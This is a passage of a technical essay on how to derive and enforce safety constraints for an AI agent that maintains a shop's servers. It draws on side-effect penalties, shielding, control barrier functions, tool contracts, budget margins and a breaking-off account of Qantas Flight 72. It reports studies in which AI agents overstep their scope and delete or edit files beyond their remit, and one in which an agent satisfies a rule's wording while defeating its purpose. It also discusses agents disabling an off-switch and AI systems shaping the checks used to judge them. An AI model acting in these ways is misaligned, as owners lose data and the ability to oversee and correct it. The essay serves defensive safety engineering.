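C1 to C3 allow many bad states. The agent could delete the product photographs, blank the returns policy or give every visitor administrator rights on the website without violating any of them. The owners could add a constraint for each, but a sceptic would think of another bad state and conclude that listing bad states is as endless as listing forbidden commands.

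The objection is partly right, since the owners may not think of the photographs until they have lost them. Krakovna and colleagues, whose work on side effects comes up below, relate this difficulty to the frame problem, which researchers have discussed since the 1960s. The problem is that a formal description of an action also has to account for everything the action leaves unchanged.

### Protecting whatever the task does not mention

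For each task, the owners can instead declare what the agent may change and count any other change as a violation. They then don't have to think of everything that needs protecting, such as photographs. For a web server upgrade, they might list the server's program files, configuration and logs. A program records the state before the agent starts and after it finishes, then reports every difference outside the declaration.

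*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this rule to office agents. It includes 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program extracts every change an agent makes, sets aside the authorised ones and some minor bookkeeping, and counts the rest as damage. Across eleven models, 15.2% of runs caused damage, with rates from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

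The headline figure, that 12.8% of successful runs did damage, includes 45 tasks in which the request is deliberately ambiguous and the agent should ask a question, but the scoring counts the goal as met whatever it does. On the other 156 tasks, the agent changed something it should not have in 4.1% of successful runs. Damage was also about twice as common for linked targets, such as a recurring meeting or a ticket tied to an email, as for unlinked ones, and most things on a shop's servers are linked to other things.

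People do not always agree on what the declaration should have allowed. Three annotators reviewed a sample of the disputed changes and reached a clear majority on 78 of them, but not on the rest. The majority agreed with the program on 72 of those 78. Counting only changes visible outside the workspace halves the damage rate to 7.6%.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared files before and after each of about 7,500 coding agent runs. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is an old settings file that holds the only copy of the live system's passwords. Three of the four agent products they show deleted the settings file. Default protection would cover it without anyone having foreseen the danger, but only if the user had declared the two rubbish files in advance, and she wanted the agent to do that sorting.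 Qu and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their method works only where someone can list the boundaries before the run.

The owners can reduce that burden by having the agent propose the list and a person approve it. Telling the agent its scope also helps. Qu and colleagues tested 76 paired scenarios with and without a paragraph that spelled out what the user had consented to. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs with out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6 running in the coding tool Claude Code. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 the share rose from 3.9% to 15.8%, so some out-of-scope actions occurred even with the paragraph. In a larger set of scenarios that also varied other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

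A before-and-after comparison only detects changes, so it misses an agent that reads the payment keys without altering any files. Qu and colleagues therefore also logged the agents' tool calls. The comparison also can't tell who made a change. Customers keep placing orders while the shop's agent works, so the database always differs afterwards. To separate the agent's changes from everyone else's, the program needs some estimate of what the shop would have looked like without the agent.

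### Penalising side effects without a list

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, worked on that idea some years before language-model agents were common. They wanted an agent to avoid needless damage without anyone having to define damage, so they subtracted a penalty for the agent's effect on the world from its reward.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures side effects by how much they reduce the agent's ability to reach possible states of the system. Each state gets a score for how easily the agent could reach it, from 1 if the system is already in that state, through lower scores for states more steps away, to 0 if the agent can never reach it. These scores are calculated from both the present state and a baseline state. The penalty is the average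 drop from the baseline scores to the present scores over all states, multiplied by a weight, and any state that scores the same or higher counts as a drop of zero. Breaking a hundred vases therefore gets a larger penalty than breaking one, whereas earlier measures based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline penalized both equally.

Choosing the baseline is the hard part, and Krakovna and colleagues built small test worlds to show how the obvious choices go wrong. The last column shows what each choice would mean for the shop.

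| Baseline | Result in the test world | Equivalent in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent takes a dish off a conveyor belt to stop a person eating it, because eating cannot be undone | The agent blocks new orders because they change the database |
| What would have happened had the agent never acted | The agent rescues a vase from the belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break | The agent restarts a crashed checkout page, then crashes it again |
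| What would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action | Neither fault, but the penalty misses delayed effects unless the agent also projects both cases forward | The agent sets the backups to expire next month, and nothing is missing today |

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the step-by-step baseline in the last row together with a different measure, attainable utility preservation. The designer picks a set of other goals, which can be random. For each goal, the agent estimates how much reward it could still collect after the action it is considering, and how much after doing nothing for one step. It adds up the absolute differences and divides by the total it could collect after doing nothing. It multiplies the result by a weight and subtracts that from its task reward.

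Ignoring the sign of the change penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues were thinking of an agent that disables its off-switch. Such an agent can pursue almost any goal better than one that is about to shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalize disabling the switch. In their grid puzzles, as few as five random goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. The simplest version still failed the off-switch puzzle because the benefit of disabling the switch came one step after the period the comparison covered.

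*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) continues work on these penalties, building on Turner's measure and again using a designated baseline action. But neither measure would give the shop a usable constraint. The average over all states is easy to compute on a small grid but infeasible on a server. A large enough reward also outweighs the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues intended this, since an agent asked for an omelette has to break eggs, but the owners do not want any reward to justify losing the last copy of the order records. And unless someone specifies which data matters, a megabyte of random scratch data counts about as much as a megabyte of orders.

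The most serious problem is the baseline of doing nothing. The step-by-step version by definition assigns no penalty to inaction, but a maintenance agent's inaction can lead to H1, because backups expire if nobody renews them.

Studies of language-model agents have mostly returned to judging actions against a declared scope, sometimes using a second model as the judge. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another model play the user from that point. In one scenario the simulated user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow. The three models they tested edited files anyway in 6 to 31 of 100 runs. A person re-read ten of the judge's audits and disagreed with three, each time because the edit had touched only comments or documentation. On a separate 1-to-10 scale for overreach, the models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5, and about seven in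 ten runs scored 1. The average run therefore did little harm, but a single bad run could still destroy an owner's records.

Default protection is the better answer to the objection, though the owners still have to write a list, now of the changes permitted for each task instead of the forbidden states. If they forget to list a permitted change, the change is refused and they lose a few minutes, whereas forgetting a bad state can lose them the photographs. They still need C1 to C3, because the declaration for a task may permit too much, and because H1 and H2 can both occur while the agent does nothing.

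### Meeting the wording and defeating the purpose

An agent can satisfy a constraint and still defeat its purpose. Lim and Neo ran a scenario in which the file the agent needed to change was read-only, and the project's instructions forbade editing such files. Two models obeyed. The third, Kimi K3, broke the rule in 13 of 100 runs. In one of those runs, it quoted the rule, left the protected file's contents alone and put the change into another file. A check that compared the protected file's contents before and after the run would have passed, but the lock would have failed if the owner's aim was to keep that part of the program unchanged.

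An agent can leave data without a full backup even if it has no bad intention. Suppose the disk is nearly full, the nightly backup fails halfway, and the agent receives an alert that no backup exists. It frees some space and runs a quicker export that leaves out the largest tables, and the alert clears. The export still satisfies the bad wording of C1 because it counts as a backup.

C1 requires a restore test for this reason. Each night, a separate machine goes through five steps:

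1. Fetch the newest copy from the backup storage.
2. Decrypt it with a key from the owners' own records and load it into an empty database.
3. Compare its order numbers with the ledger, and the month's takings with the payment company's figure.
4. Open a sample of orders through the shop's own order page.
5. Store the date and a fingerprint of the copy, then erase the test database, which is full of customers' details.

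A truncated file fails to load, and a backup fails to decrypt if the agent has discarded its key. An export without its largest tables does not match the ledger, and one with the right order numbers but blank amounts does not match the takings. A quick hourly check of the fingerprint can confirm that the copy has not changed since it passed the test. The test can still miss a few wrong addresses in orders outside the sample.

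The agent must not be able to log in to the test machine or edit the test, because an agent whose job is to keep the shop's checks passing may change a check to make it pass. Carlucci and colleagues list as a hazard an AI system influencing the criteria by which people judge it, and they describe how this could happen through ordinary work. An agent writes code along with its tests and documentation, and these become the standard against which reviewers judge its next piece of work. They derived this pattern from their model and have not observed it in a company.

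The restore test also measures how long a restore takes. If it takes nineteen hours, the shop can satisfy C1 and still be unable to serve customers for most of a day, as some of PocketOS's clients were. The owners can add a separate constraint that limits restore time.

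## Working out which actions a constraint allows

C1 to C3 describe acceptable states, but the agent asks to run commands, so somebody has to work out which commands the constraints permit. Refusing every command that leads straight to a hazard is not enough, because a command that looks harmless can make a later hazard possible. If the shop has two copies of the order records and the agent deletes one, a copy still exists, so H1 has not occurred. But if the remaining disk fails that night, the shop loses its records because the agent deleted the other copy.

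The rules have to account for a command and what may happen after it. Given a model of both, a program can derive the rules from the constraint.

### The set of states in which the agent can stay

The derivation starts from four things:

- the states *s* that the controlled process can be in;
- the actions *a* that the agent can take, counting "do nothing" as one of them;
- Post(*s*, *a*), the set of all states the process could be in one step after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, including the effects of disk faults, customers and anything else that happens during the step;
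- the hazardous set, which contains every state in which the hazard exists.

Control engineers call a set of states controlled invariant if, in each state *s* of the set, the agent has at least one action *a* for which every member of Post(*s*, *a*) is also in the set. Let W be the largest controlled invariant set of non-hazardous states. The allowed actions in state *s* are then all the actions for which Post(*s*, *a*) ⊆ W. An action with even one possible outcome outside W is not allowed, however many of its other outcomes are inside W.

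The definition looks circular because W appears in its own description. A program gets around this by starting with a set that may be too large and shrinking it:

1. Start with all the non-hazardous states.
2. For each state in the set, look for an action whose possible next states are all in the set. Remove every state that has no such action.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

The program needs several rounds because removing one state can take away another state's only good action. If the number of states is finite, the program eventually stops. The remaining set has the required property because the last round found a good action for every state in it. It is also the largest such set. Any other set with the property lies inside the starting set, and no round removes any of its states, because each one has an action that leads only to states in the same set, which are all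 still present.

### Three copies and one failure

In a simplified version of C1, the agent manages all the copies. The shop can store up to three copies of the order records, each on its own disk. At each step the agent makes a copy, deletes one or does nothing, and then at most one copy fails. With three copies the storage is full, so making another replaces an old one. The hazard is having no copies.

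| Copies now | After copying | After deleting | After doing nothing | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 or 2 | 2 or 1 | 3 or 2 | Copy, delete, do nothing |
| 2 | 3 or 2 | 1 or 0 | 2 or 1 | Copy, do nothing |
| 1 | 2 or 1 | 0 | 1 or 0 | Copy |

The program starts with the set of states {1, 2, 3}. In each of them, copying leads only to states in the set, so the first round removes nothing and W is {1, 2, 3}. Comparing each entry with W gives the last column.

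The agent may delete a copy when there are three, but not when there are two. A single copy is not yet a hazard, but it could fail before the agent replaces the deleted one. When there is only one copy, the agent must make another, and doing nothing is as unsafe as deleting it. Applying the same test therefore gives both an unsafe command and an unsafe omission, which STPA lists as separate categories. To get rules about commands that come too late, the owners would have to add a clock to the state.

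Small changes in the model can change which actions are allowed. In the table, the failure comes after the agent has acted. But copying a large database can take hours, and a disk may fail before the copy is finished. If the failure comes first, a shop with one copy may lose it before any action by the agent takes effect, so the first round removes state 1. In the second round, state 2 stays because copying from it leads to 2 or 3, and state 3 stays too. W is now {2, 3}, so the agent must copy when it has two copies and may not delete even when it has three.

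If two copies can fail in each step while the agent can make only one, the program removes every state. Extra storage would not help, since every step could leave the shop with one copy fewer. An empty W means that no rule for the agent can prevent the hazard. The owners would have to change the process, for instance by making copies faster.

The assumption that at most one copy fails also requires the copies to be independent. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its data, so counting them as separate copies would have given the wrong W.

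### When checking the next state is enough

The calculation is only necessary when the process can change without the agent acting. If refusing a command always leaves the system unchanged, doing nothing is a safe action in every non-hazardous state, so W contains all non-hazardous states. The rule is then to refuse any change that would put the system in a hazardous state.

C3, the constraint on payment keys, comes close to this case. Permissions mostly stay as they are until somebody changes them, so a program can judge each change by its immediate result.

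Cloud spending is different because charges arrive later. Suppose the shop has spent $3,000 this month and the agent asks to reserve a machine for $2,500, with no right to cancel. Right after the reservation, the bill is still $3,000, under the $5,000 limit, but no later action can stop it from reaching $5,500, so this state is outside W. C2 already rules out the reservation because the owners did part of the W calculation by hand when they wrote it to count committed charges as well as those on the bill.

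### Deriving the rules from tables

Safety engineers often have no model from which to calculate Post. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) gives STPA a formal structure that uses the engineers' judgment instead. It defines the context of a command as a set of values, one for each variable used to state the hazards.

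Thomas's example is a controller for train doors. The hazards are doors that close on a person, doors that open while the train is moving or away from a platform, and passengers who cannot get out in an emergency. These hazards determine the variables: whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether there is an emergency and whether someone is in the doorway. A program pairs every combination of values with every command, and engineers remove the harmless pairs. They can't automate this step early in a project because, as Thomas notes, a detailed model of the system's behaviour usually does not exist yet.

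The list of contexts grows quickly as variables are added, but many rows can be merged. Four variables with two values each give sixteen contexts. Thomas's chapter in *An STPA Primer* (2013) uses only six rows to show when not opening the doors is hazardous, because the other three variables make no difference when the train is moving.

A program then turns the judgments into requirements, forbidding a command in contexts where giving it causes a hazard and requiring it in contexts where withholding it does. In the backup example, when there is one copy, copying is required and deleting is forbidden. If giving a command and withholding it both cause a hazard in the same context, the requirements conflict, and the program flags the context for the engineers.

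If a fire starts on a moving train, opening the doors may injure passengers, and keeping them closed may trap them. Thomas's check detects this conflict, and the primer suggests letting passengers move to the next car while the brakes stop the train. The removal procedure would instead delete the conflicted state and then forbid any action that could lead to it. Since a fire can start at any time, the train could never leave the station. A worst-case model needs to include only realistic outcomes, or W shrinks until the system is useless.

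The tables also cover contexts that are already hazardous, whereas W gives no allowed actions for states outside it. The primer requires engineers to analyse these contexts because the controller must try to bring the system back to a safe state. The shop's owners need a separate instruction for when they have no complete copy, such as stopping all writes to the database and calling a person.

According to the primer, the method finds every unsafe control action for the conditions considered. Engineers can still miss some if they leave out a condition or misjudge a row. When the developers of STPA applied the method to tables they had made earlier by expert review, they "invariably found missing entries". A program that calculates W avoids misjudged rows if Post is right, but it can't detect a missing variable either.

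### Shields for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a penalty for harm teaches an agent only after the harm has occurred. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed calculating the allowed actions before training begins and enforcing them with a program called a shield.

Shielding treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment, which the agent wins by never visiting an unsafe state. W is the set of states from which the agent can guarantee a win. One type of shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The other lets the agent choose and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe.

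"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" uses the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out regardless. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The resulting game has 602 states, and the shield derived from it keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres per second add 6 litres, so opening the valve at 93 leaves the tank at 99 at worst, while opening it at 94 could fill the tank. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

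The 93-litre rule follows from the tank's limits and a rough model of the flows, so nobody had to write it by hand. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if, according to the model, the action could lead to a violation.

The proof holds only while the tank behaves as the model assumes. If the tank does something the model ruled out, such as gaining 5 litres in a second, the game counts as won from then on, and the shield allows every action. Alshiekh and colleagues chose this deliberately, because no shield can account for behaviour outside its model. But this means the protection ends just when something unexpected has happened. A designer could instead have the shield stop the process and raise an alarm then.

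A shield that can replace an action can also correct an omission. If the shop has one copy and the agent does nothing, the shield can make a second copy.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the worst-case assumption. Its method automatically generates a model from small grid worlds, calculates the risk of each action in each state, and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. In a world with lava, the shielded agents kept their distance from it and had few accidents. An agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. A threshold would also let the train leave the station, but it requires a believable probability for each outcome.

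### Control barrier functions

Levels, speeds and temperatures change smoothly, and listing their states one by one is awkward. Control engineers use a control barrier function instead. They write the process as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, f(x) is how the state changes without any control, u is the control input and g(x) is the effect of each unit of control. They then choose a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controller may use any input u that satisfies

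∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The gradient ∇h(x) is how fast h changes as the state changes. The first term is the rate at which h would change if the controller did nothing, and the second is what the control adds, so their sum is the actual rate of change of h. The right-hand side is the fastest fall that the rule permits. The engineer chooses α, an increasing function that equals zero when h does, so h may fall quickly far from the edge but may not fall at all on it.

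Suppose the tank has an adjustable valve and loses a steady 0.5 litres per second. Let x be the level and h = 100 − x, the space left. With an inflow of u, the space grows at a rate of 0.5 − u. With α(h) = 0.1h, the inequality becomes 0.5 − u ≥ −0.1(100 − x), or u ≤ 0.5 + 0.1(100 − x). The valve may admit up to 5.5 litres per second when the tank is half full, 1.5 at 90 litres, and 0.5 at 100 litres, which matches the outflow.

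The function h qualifies only if, at every state in the safe set, some available input satisfies the inequality, which is also required of W. Finding such a function is the hard part. For a car approaching a cliff, engineers can use the distance to the edge minus the stopping distance, which is v²/(2b) for a car at speed v that can brake at rate b. The distance to the edge alone does not qualify, because braking changes the car's speed at once but its distance only later. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 40 metres, so the car must be braking fully when it is 40 metres from the edge.

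Overspending is the only one of the shop's hazards that builds up gradually enough for this method. A similar rule would let the agent commit at most a tenth of the remaining budget each day, which is $300 when $3,000 is left and $20 when $200 is left. Deleting a table happens in one step, so there is no rate to limit.

### Why the calculation fails for a shell

All these methods need Post, which nobody can write down for an arbitrary shell command. The command may run a program, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a given table. The command's effect also depends on files, network replies and other programs, which the model would have to include.

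The owners could assume the worst and let Post contain every result that the agent's credentials permit. If those credentials allow it to delete every backup, then "no copies" is a possible result of any command in any state, so the derived rule is that the agent may never use the shell. This rule is correct, but it prevents the agent from maintaining the owners' servers.

The worst-case assumption becomes useful when the credentials permit less. C1 requires a backup in storage that no credential within the agent's reach can alter. No shell command can destroy such a backup, so the owners know one fact about Post for every possible command without analysing any of them.

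The same problem arises with learned controllers. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) apply STPA to a neural network that flies a delivery drone. They judge it intractable to analyse every state and action at once, and note that shields work poorly against behaviour their designers did not anticipate. They divide the flight into phases and test each one under disturbances such as wind and sensor noise. This can reveal hazards, but they acknowledge that it cannot provide a formal guarantee.

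### When even a complete model gives no answer

For permissions, an exact list of commands may not be enough to work out which actions a constraint allows. In 1976 the computer scientists Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman modelled a protection system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Each cell holds rights, such as "read" or "own". Every command first tests whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. They asked whether, starting from a given table, some sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it.

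They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every such system. The table can grow without limit, so its commands can simulate any computer program, using the cells as memory, and the designer can arrange for the right to leak if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that predicted every leak would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. In terms of W, there are infinitely many states, and the rounds of removal may never end.

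The result affects C3, which forbids the agent from holding any credential that can read or create a payment key. If the agent holds a credential that can do neither but can create other credentials with any permission, it satisfies C3 and can still reach the keys in two commands. The owners could extend C3 to cover two steps, then three, but the theorem rules out a general method for finding every such chain.

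The owners can deal with this in two ways. If the agent can't create accounts, roles or credentials, the table has a fixed size, and a program can in principle search all its possible contents. Alternatively, a program can test each change of permissions against C3 before the change takes effect. It would refuse the second credential, the one that can read the keys, so the owners would not have to foresee the chain. This test only has to inspect the table that the change would produce, so it works even if no program can compute whether a right could ever leak.

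### Replacing the shell with tools that have contracts

The owners can replace the agent's shell with tools whose effects they can describe. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) attaches a contract to each tool. The precondition specifies what must be true before a call and the postcondition specifies what will be true afterwards, so the contracts supply an approximate Post. Separate policy rules cover the order of calls. For example, before an airline agent cancels a booking, it must check that none of the booking's flights has been flown. A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the company's documents, and people check them against the policy clause by clause.

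For each task, the agent writes a plan with explicit steps and branches. Dafny, a program that checks mathematical proofs about code, then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the contracts and rules and that none gets stuck. In one example, the plan looked up a booking, checked that it was less than 24 hours old and cancelled it, but didn't check for flown flights. Dafny rejected the plan before the agent had called any tool. During execution, a monitor checks each call again, since the agent may depart from its plan or the proof may be incomplete. If a tool's result violates its postcondition, the monitor aborts the run, because the contract and everything that relied on it were wrong.

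On 207 tasks with four models, He and colleagues report no violations, while the best baseline conformed in at most 93% of cases. The absence of violations is less impressive than it looks, because conformance means obeying the same rules that the monitor enforces. The increase in task completion, 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best baseline, is more informative. They attribute it to the plan, which shows a blocked agent another way forward.

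For the shop, a tool that deletes one backup could have the precondition that three copies exist, as in the table above, and the postcondition that exactly one fewer remains. But tools this specific won't cover the unforeseen faults that come up in maintenance. If the owner adds a "run any command" tool for those, its only accurate postcondition is that anything may have changed.

### Predicting unsafe states from past runs

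Another substitute estimates where the agent is heading from what it has done before. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes each state by a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often each state follows each other state in recorded runs. In its example, the stove went from off to on in 31 of 184 steps taken from one state, which gives a probability of 16.85%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. During a new run, the monitor calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

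They tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, using 30 recorded runs per task.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the agent below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stops the agent below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the agent below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stops the agent below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
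| Warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest monitor prevented most unsafe runs by leaving nine tasks in ten undone. With a warning in its prompt, the agent completed most of the tasks it had completed without one, but one run in seven was still unsafe.

Tests on driving software show the same trade-off. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave 0.01 to 15.84 seconds of warning, depending on the scenario. At 0.7, it gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but also raised an alarm in every safe run.

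Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 30 runs are too few for a formal guarantee, which would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs in the household tasks. Even that guarantee would cover errors in the counts but not a poor choice of conditions.

A bigger problem for the shop is that its worst hazards are rare. Suppose the agent has been in the state "two copies" 30 times and the records have never vanished. Wang and colleagues avoid estimates of zero by adding one to the count of each permitted transition. With four permitted next states, the estimated chance of losing everything in the next step is 1/(30 + 4), or about 3%. Because that figure comes from the correction, a careful agent would get the same estimate as a reckless one that had not yet lost the records. The method works better for frequent mistakes, and changing the agent's model would require new runs.

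### Trying the change first

A program that cannot predict what a command will do can often run it provisionally and check the result. Databases support this through transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. The program opens a transaction, runs the agent's commands, and tests the constraint. It commits the changes if the constraint holds and rolls them back if it doesn't. For changes to servers, the program can run the command on a temporary copy first, and on the live machine only if the copy still satisfies the constraint.

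Post contains every possible outcome, including later faults, but a trial shows only one, so the test has to be stricter than the hazard. In the backup example, the state after the command must be in W and must still be in W if one more copy fails, so at least two copies must exist when the command finishes. This condition reproduces the table of allowed actions. Deletion is allowed with three copies but not with two, and with one copy the only allowed action is making another. Because the condition doesn't name any command, it also applies to a script that nobody has read.

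Trials have gaps that the owners need to fix one by one. An agent's script can contain its own commit, which ends the transaction before the test. In some databases, including MySQL, dropping a table commits the open transaction automatically. A script that schedules a deletion for next week passes its trial today, so the test must also cover scheduled jobs. Customers keep ordering between the trial and the real run, so the command may act on different data.

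The shop can't roll back emails, payments or requests to a cloud provider, because they leave its systems at once. The deletion at PocketOS was a request to a cloud provider. The provider can make such a request reversible by delaying it, as Railway now does for 48 hours. The trial copy can also create a hazard, since a full copy of the payment server contains the payment keys and would violate C3.

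## Setting margins when readings are late or wrong

The rule for the three backup copies assumed that whoever applies it knows how many copies exist. For cloud spending, the owners know only the provider's reported figure, which is some hours old. If the agent keeps working until the reported bill reaches $5,000, the shop will already have spent more. The safeguard therefore has to act at a lower level, and the margin is the difference between that level and the one at which the hazard begins.

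### Calculating the margin for the budget

Suppose the billing figure is always 6 hours old, stopping the agent and everything it has started takes 1 hour, and spending can reach $100 an hour. When the bill reads R, the true total may already be R + $600, and stopping can add another $100. The total stays within C2 only if

R + 600 + 100 ≤ 5,000, or R ≤ 4,300,

so the owners have to stop the agent when the bill reads $4,300.

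The $100 margin would be necessary even if the bill updated instantly, because the agent needs room to stop before the limit. W therefore contains every total up to $4,900, from which the agent can still stop in time. The other $600 covers spending that the reading may not yet show. When the reading is $4,300, the true total could be anywhere from $4,300 to $4,900, and the agent may continue only while every possible total is in W. The states that remain after subtracting both margins form the safety envelope, within which the owners let the agent work.

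Each number has to be a worst case. If a monitor reads the bill only once an hour, it could read $4,299 and then $4,399 an hour later, so the level has to drop to $4,200. The $100 an hour can't come from past bills, because those cover ordinary weeks and the margin is for the week when the agent starts fifty machines by mistake. The owners need a quota from the provider that makes a higher rate impossible.

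Six hours is optimistic for some providers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updates its budget figures up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update. If the figure can be 12 hours old, the agent has to stop at $3,700. AWS commits only to updating billing data at least once a day, and if the figure were 24 hours old, the agent would have to stop at $2,500, half the budget. These limits don't account for the further delay between using a resource and being charged for it.

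A large margin can also leave much of the owners' budget unspent. In a quiet month the agent might cost $5 an hour, so when the bill reads $4,300 the true total is $4,330, and the safeguard stops the agent with almost $670 left. The owners can shrink the margin by limiting how fast the agent spends. At a maximum of $20 an hour, the seven hours cost at most $140, so the agent can work until the bill reads $4,860. The limit doesn't have to apply all month. A monitor could impose it when the bill reads $4,000, so that it takes effect when the true total is at most $4,700, and then stop the agent when the bill reads $4,860.

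Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* advises customers to set a spending cap slightly below their absolute limit because cost reports lag. Exact figures can take more than 24 hours, so Google compares the cap with a faster estimate based on list prices. The estimate leaves out discounts, so it tends to stop a customer early. Once it passes the cap, Google pauses new use of the service but completes requests already under way, and the customer pays for any spending over the cap. Rented disks and machines keep running and adding charges.

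Each cap covers one service in one project, and the four eligible services do not include ordinary rented servers or disks. The shop could use these caps as an extra barrier, but C2 limits the total across all its accounts.

### Reserving money before the agent spends it

The delay arises because a bill records spending after it happens. The owners can avoid it by keeping their own ledger and making the agent request a reservation before each job for the most that the job could cost. A program adds that amount to the ledger's total if the result is within $5,000, and otherwise refuses the request. When the job ends, the program replaces the reservation with the actual cost, so a job that reserved $150 and cost $90 frees $60. The owners no longer need the $700 margin, because the ledger includes each expense before it happens.

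Reservations matter even when the ledger is up to date. Suppose it shows $4,800 and two agents, which can read it but not reserve money, each want to spend $150. Each sees that $4,950 would be within the limit and spends the money. The total is now $5,100, which is over the limit, although both readings were correct and both agents followed the rule. With reservations, the program checks the limit and adds the amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The first request raises the total to $4,950, and the program refuses the second because it would raise the total to $5,100.

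The owners could instead keep a margin for overlapping requests. For two agents that each spend up to $150 at a time, the margin would be $150. For the 200 helper agents from the earlier example, it would be 199 × $150, or $29,850, which is about six times the budget.

Backups have the same problem. The rule derived earlier allows the agent to delete a copy when there are three. If two agents each count three copies at the same moment and each delete one, only one copy is left, and the next disk fault could destroy the records. One program has to handle all changes to the copies, one at a time, and recount them before each change.

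Reservations have their own drawbacks. A rented machine has no fixed price because it runs until somebody stops it, so the agent has to reserve money for a period, such as $48 for a day at $2 an hour. If the agent does not renew, a program has to shut the machine down before the reserved money runs out. If the agent crashes, its reserved money has to stay unavailable until someone confirms that its machines have stopped, since they may still be running. High estimates also lead the program to refuse jobs that would have fitted the budget.

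The ledger also misses any purchase that bypasses it, and whether a purchase can do that depends on where the check runs. The late bill helps catch these purchases. If the provider charged more for Tuesday than the ledger recorded for that day, something spent money without reserving it.

### When one command crosses the whole margin

The $4,300 level protects the budget only if spending rises gradually. The $2,500 commitment described earlier, which the agent cannot cancel, breaks the $5,000 limit in one request. Only a stopping level so low that the agent could hardly work would prevent that. The owners have to check such purchases beforehand, through a reservation, or withhold permission to make them.

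Deletion works the same way. The number of complete copies of the order records drops from one to zero with no intermediate reading that could trigger an intervention, and a monitor that checks every five minutes may detect the loss up to five minutes after it happens. Keeping three copies adds some margin, but only if no single command can delete them all, as one did at PocketOS.

The owners can sometimes create a margin in time instead, like Railway's 48-hour wait before a deletion. The delay must be longer than it takes someone to notice the request and cancel it. If a person reviews pending deletions every weekday morning, 48 hours is enough for requests made from Monday to Thursday. But a deletion requested at six on Friday evening takes effect on Sunday evening, before Monday's review. The shop needs either a longer delay or someone to review deletions at weekends. Delays also cost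 money, because the shop pays for the disk until the deletion happens.

For emails and payments, the check has to come first, using a reading that is current at that moment.

### Qantas Flight 72

Unlike old readings, which were correct when taken, some readings are wrong from the start, and a safeguard that acts on one can cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its computers pushed the nose down. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, attributes this to false values from one of the three units that supply flight data to the computers, a few of which the computers' software let through.

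The computers were protecting the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the angle at which they meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. If this angle gets too high, the computers lower the nose by moving the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail. This protection constrains the aircraft's state, so it applies whether a gust, a fault or the pilot raised the angle.

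For most measurements, the computers used the middle one of the three units' values, so one false value could not affect them much. Airbus treated the angle of attack differently. Two of its three sensors sit close together on the right side of the aircraft, and both can be wrong in the same way when it flies slightly sideways. The computers therefore averaged the value from the left sensor with one from the right, and used all three to detect faults:

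1. If either of the two values strayed too far from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good figure for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the fault lasted more than 1 second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
3. If it did not, they accepted the next pair of values after the 1.2 seconds without comparing them with the third.

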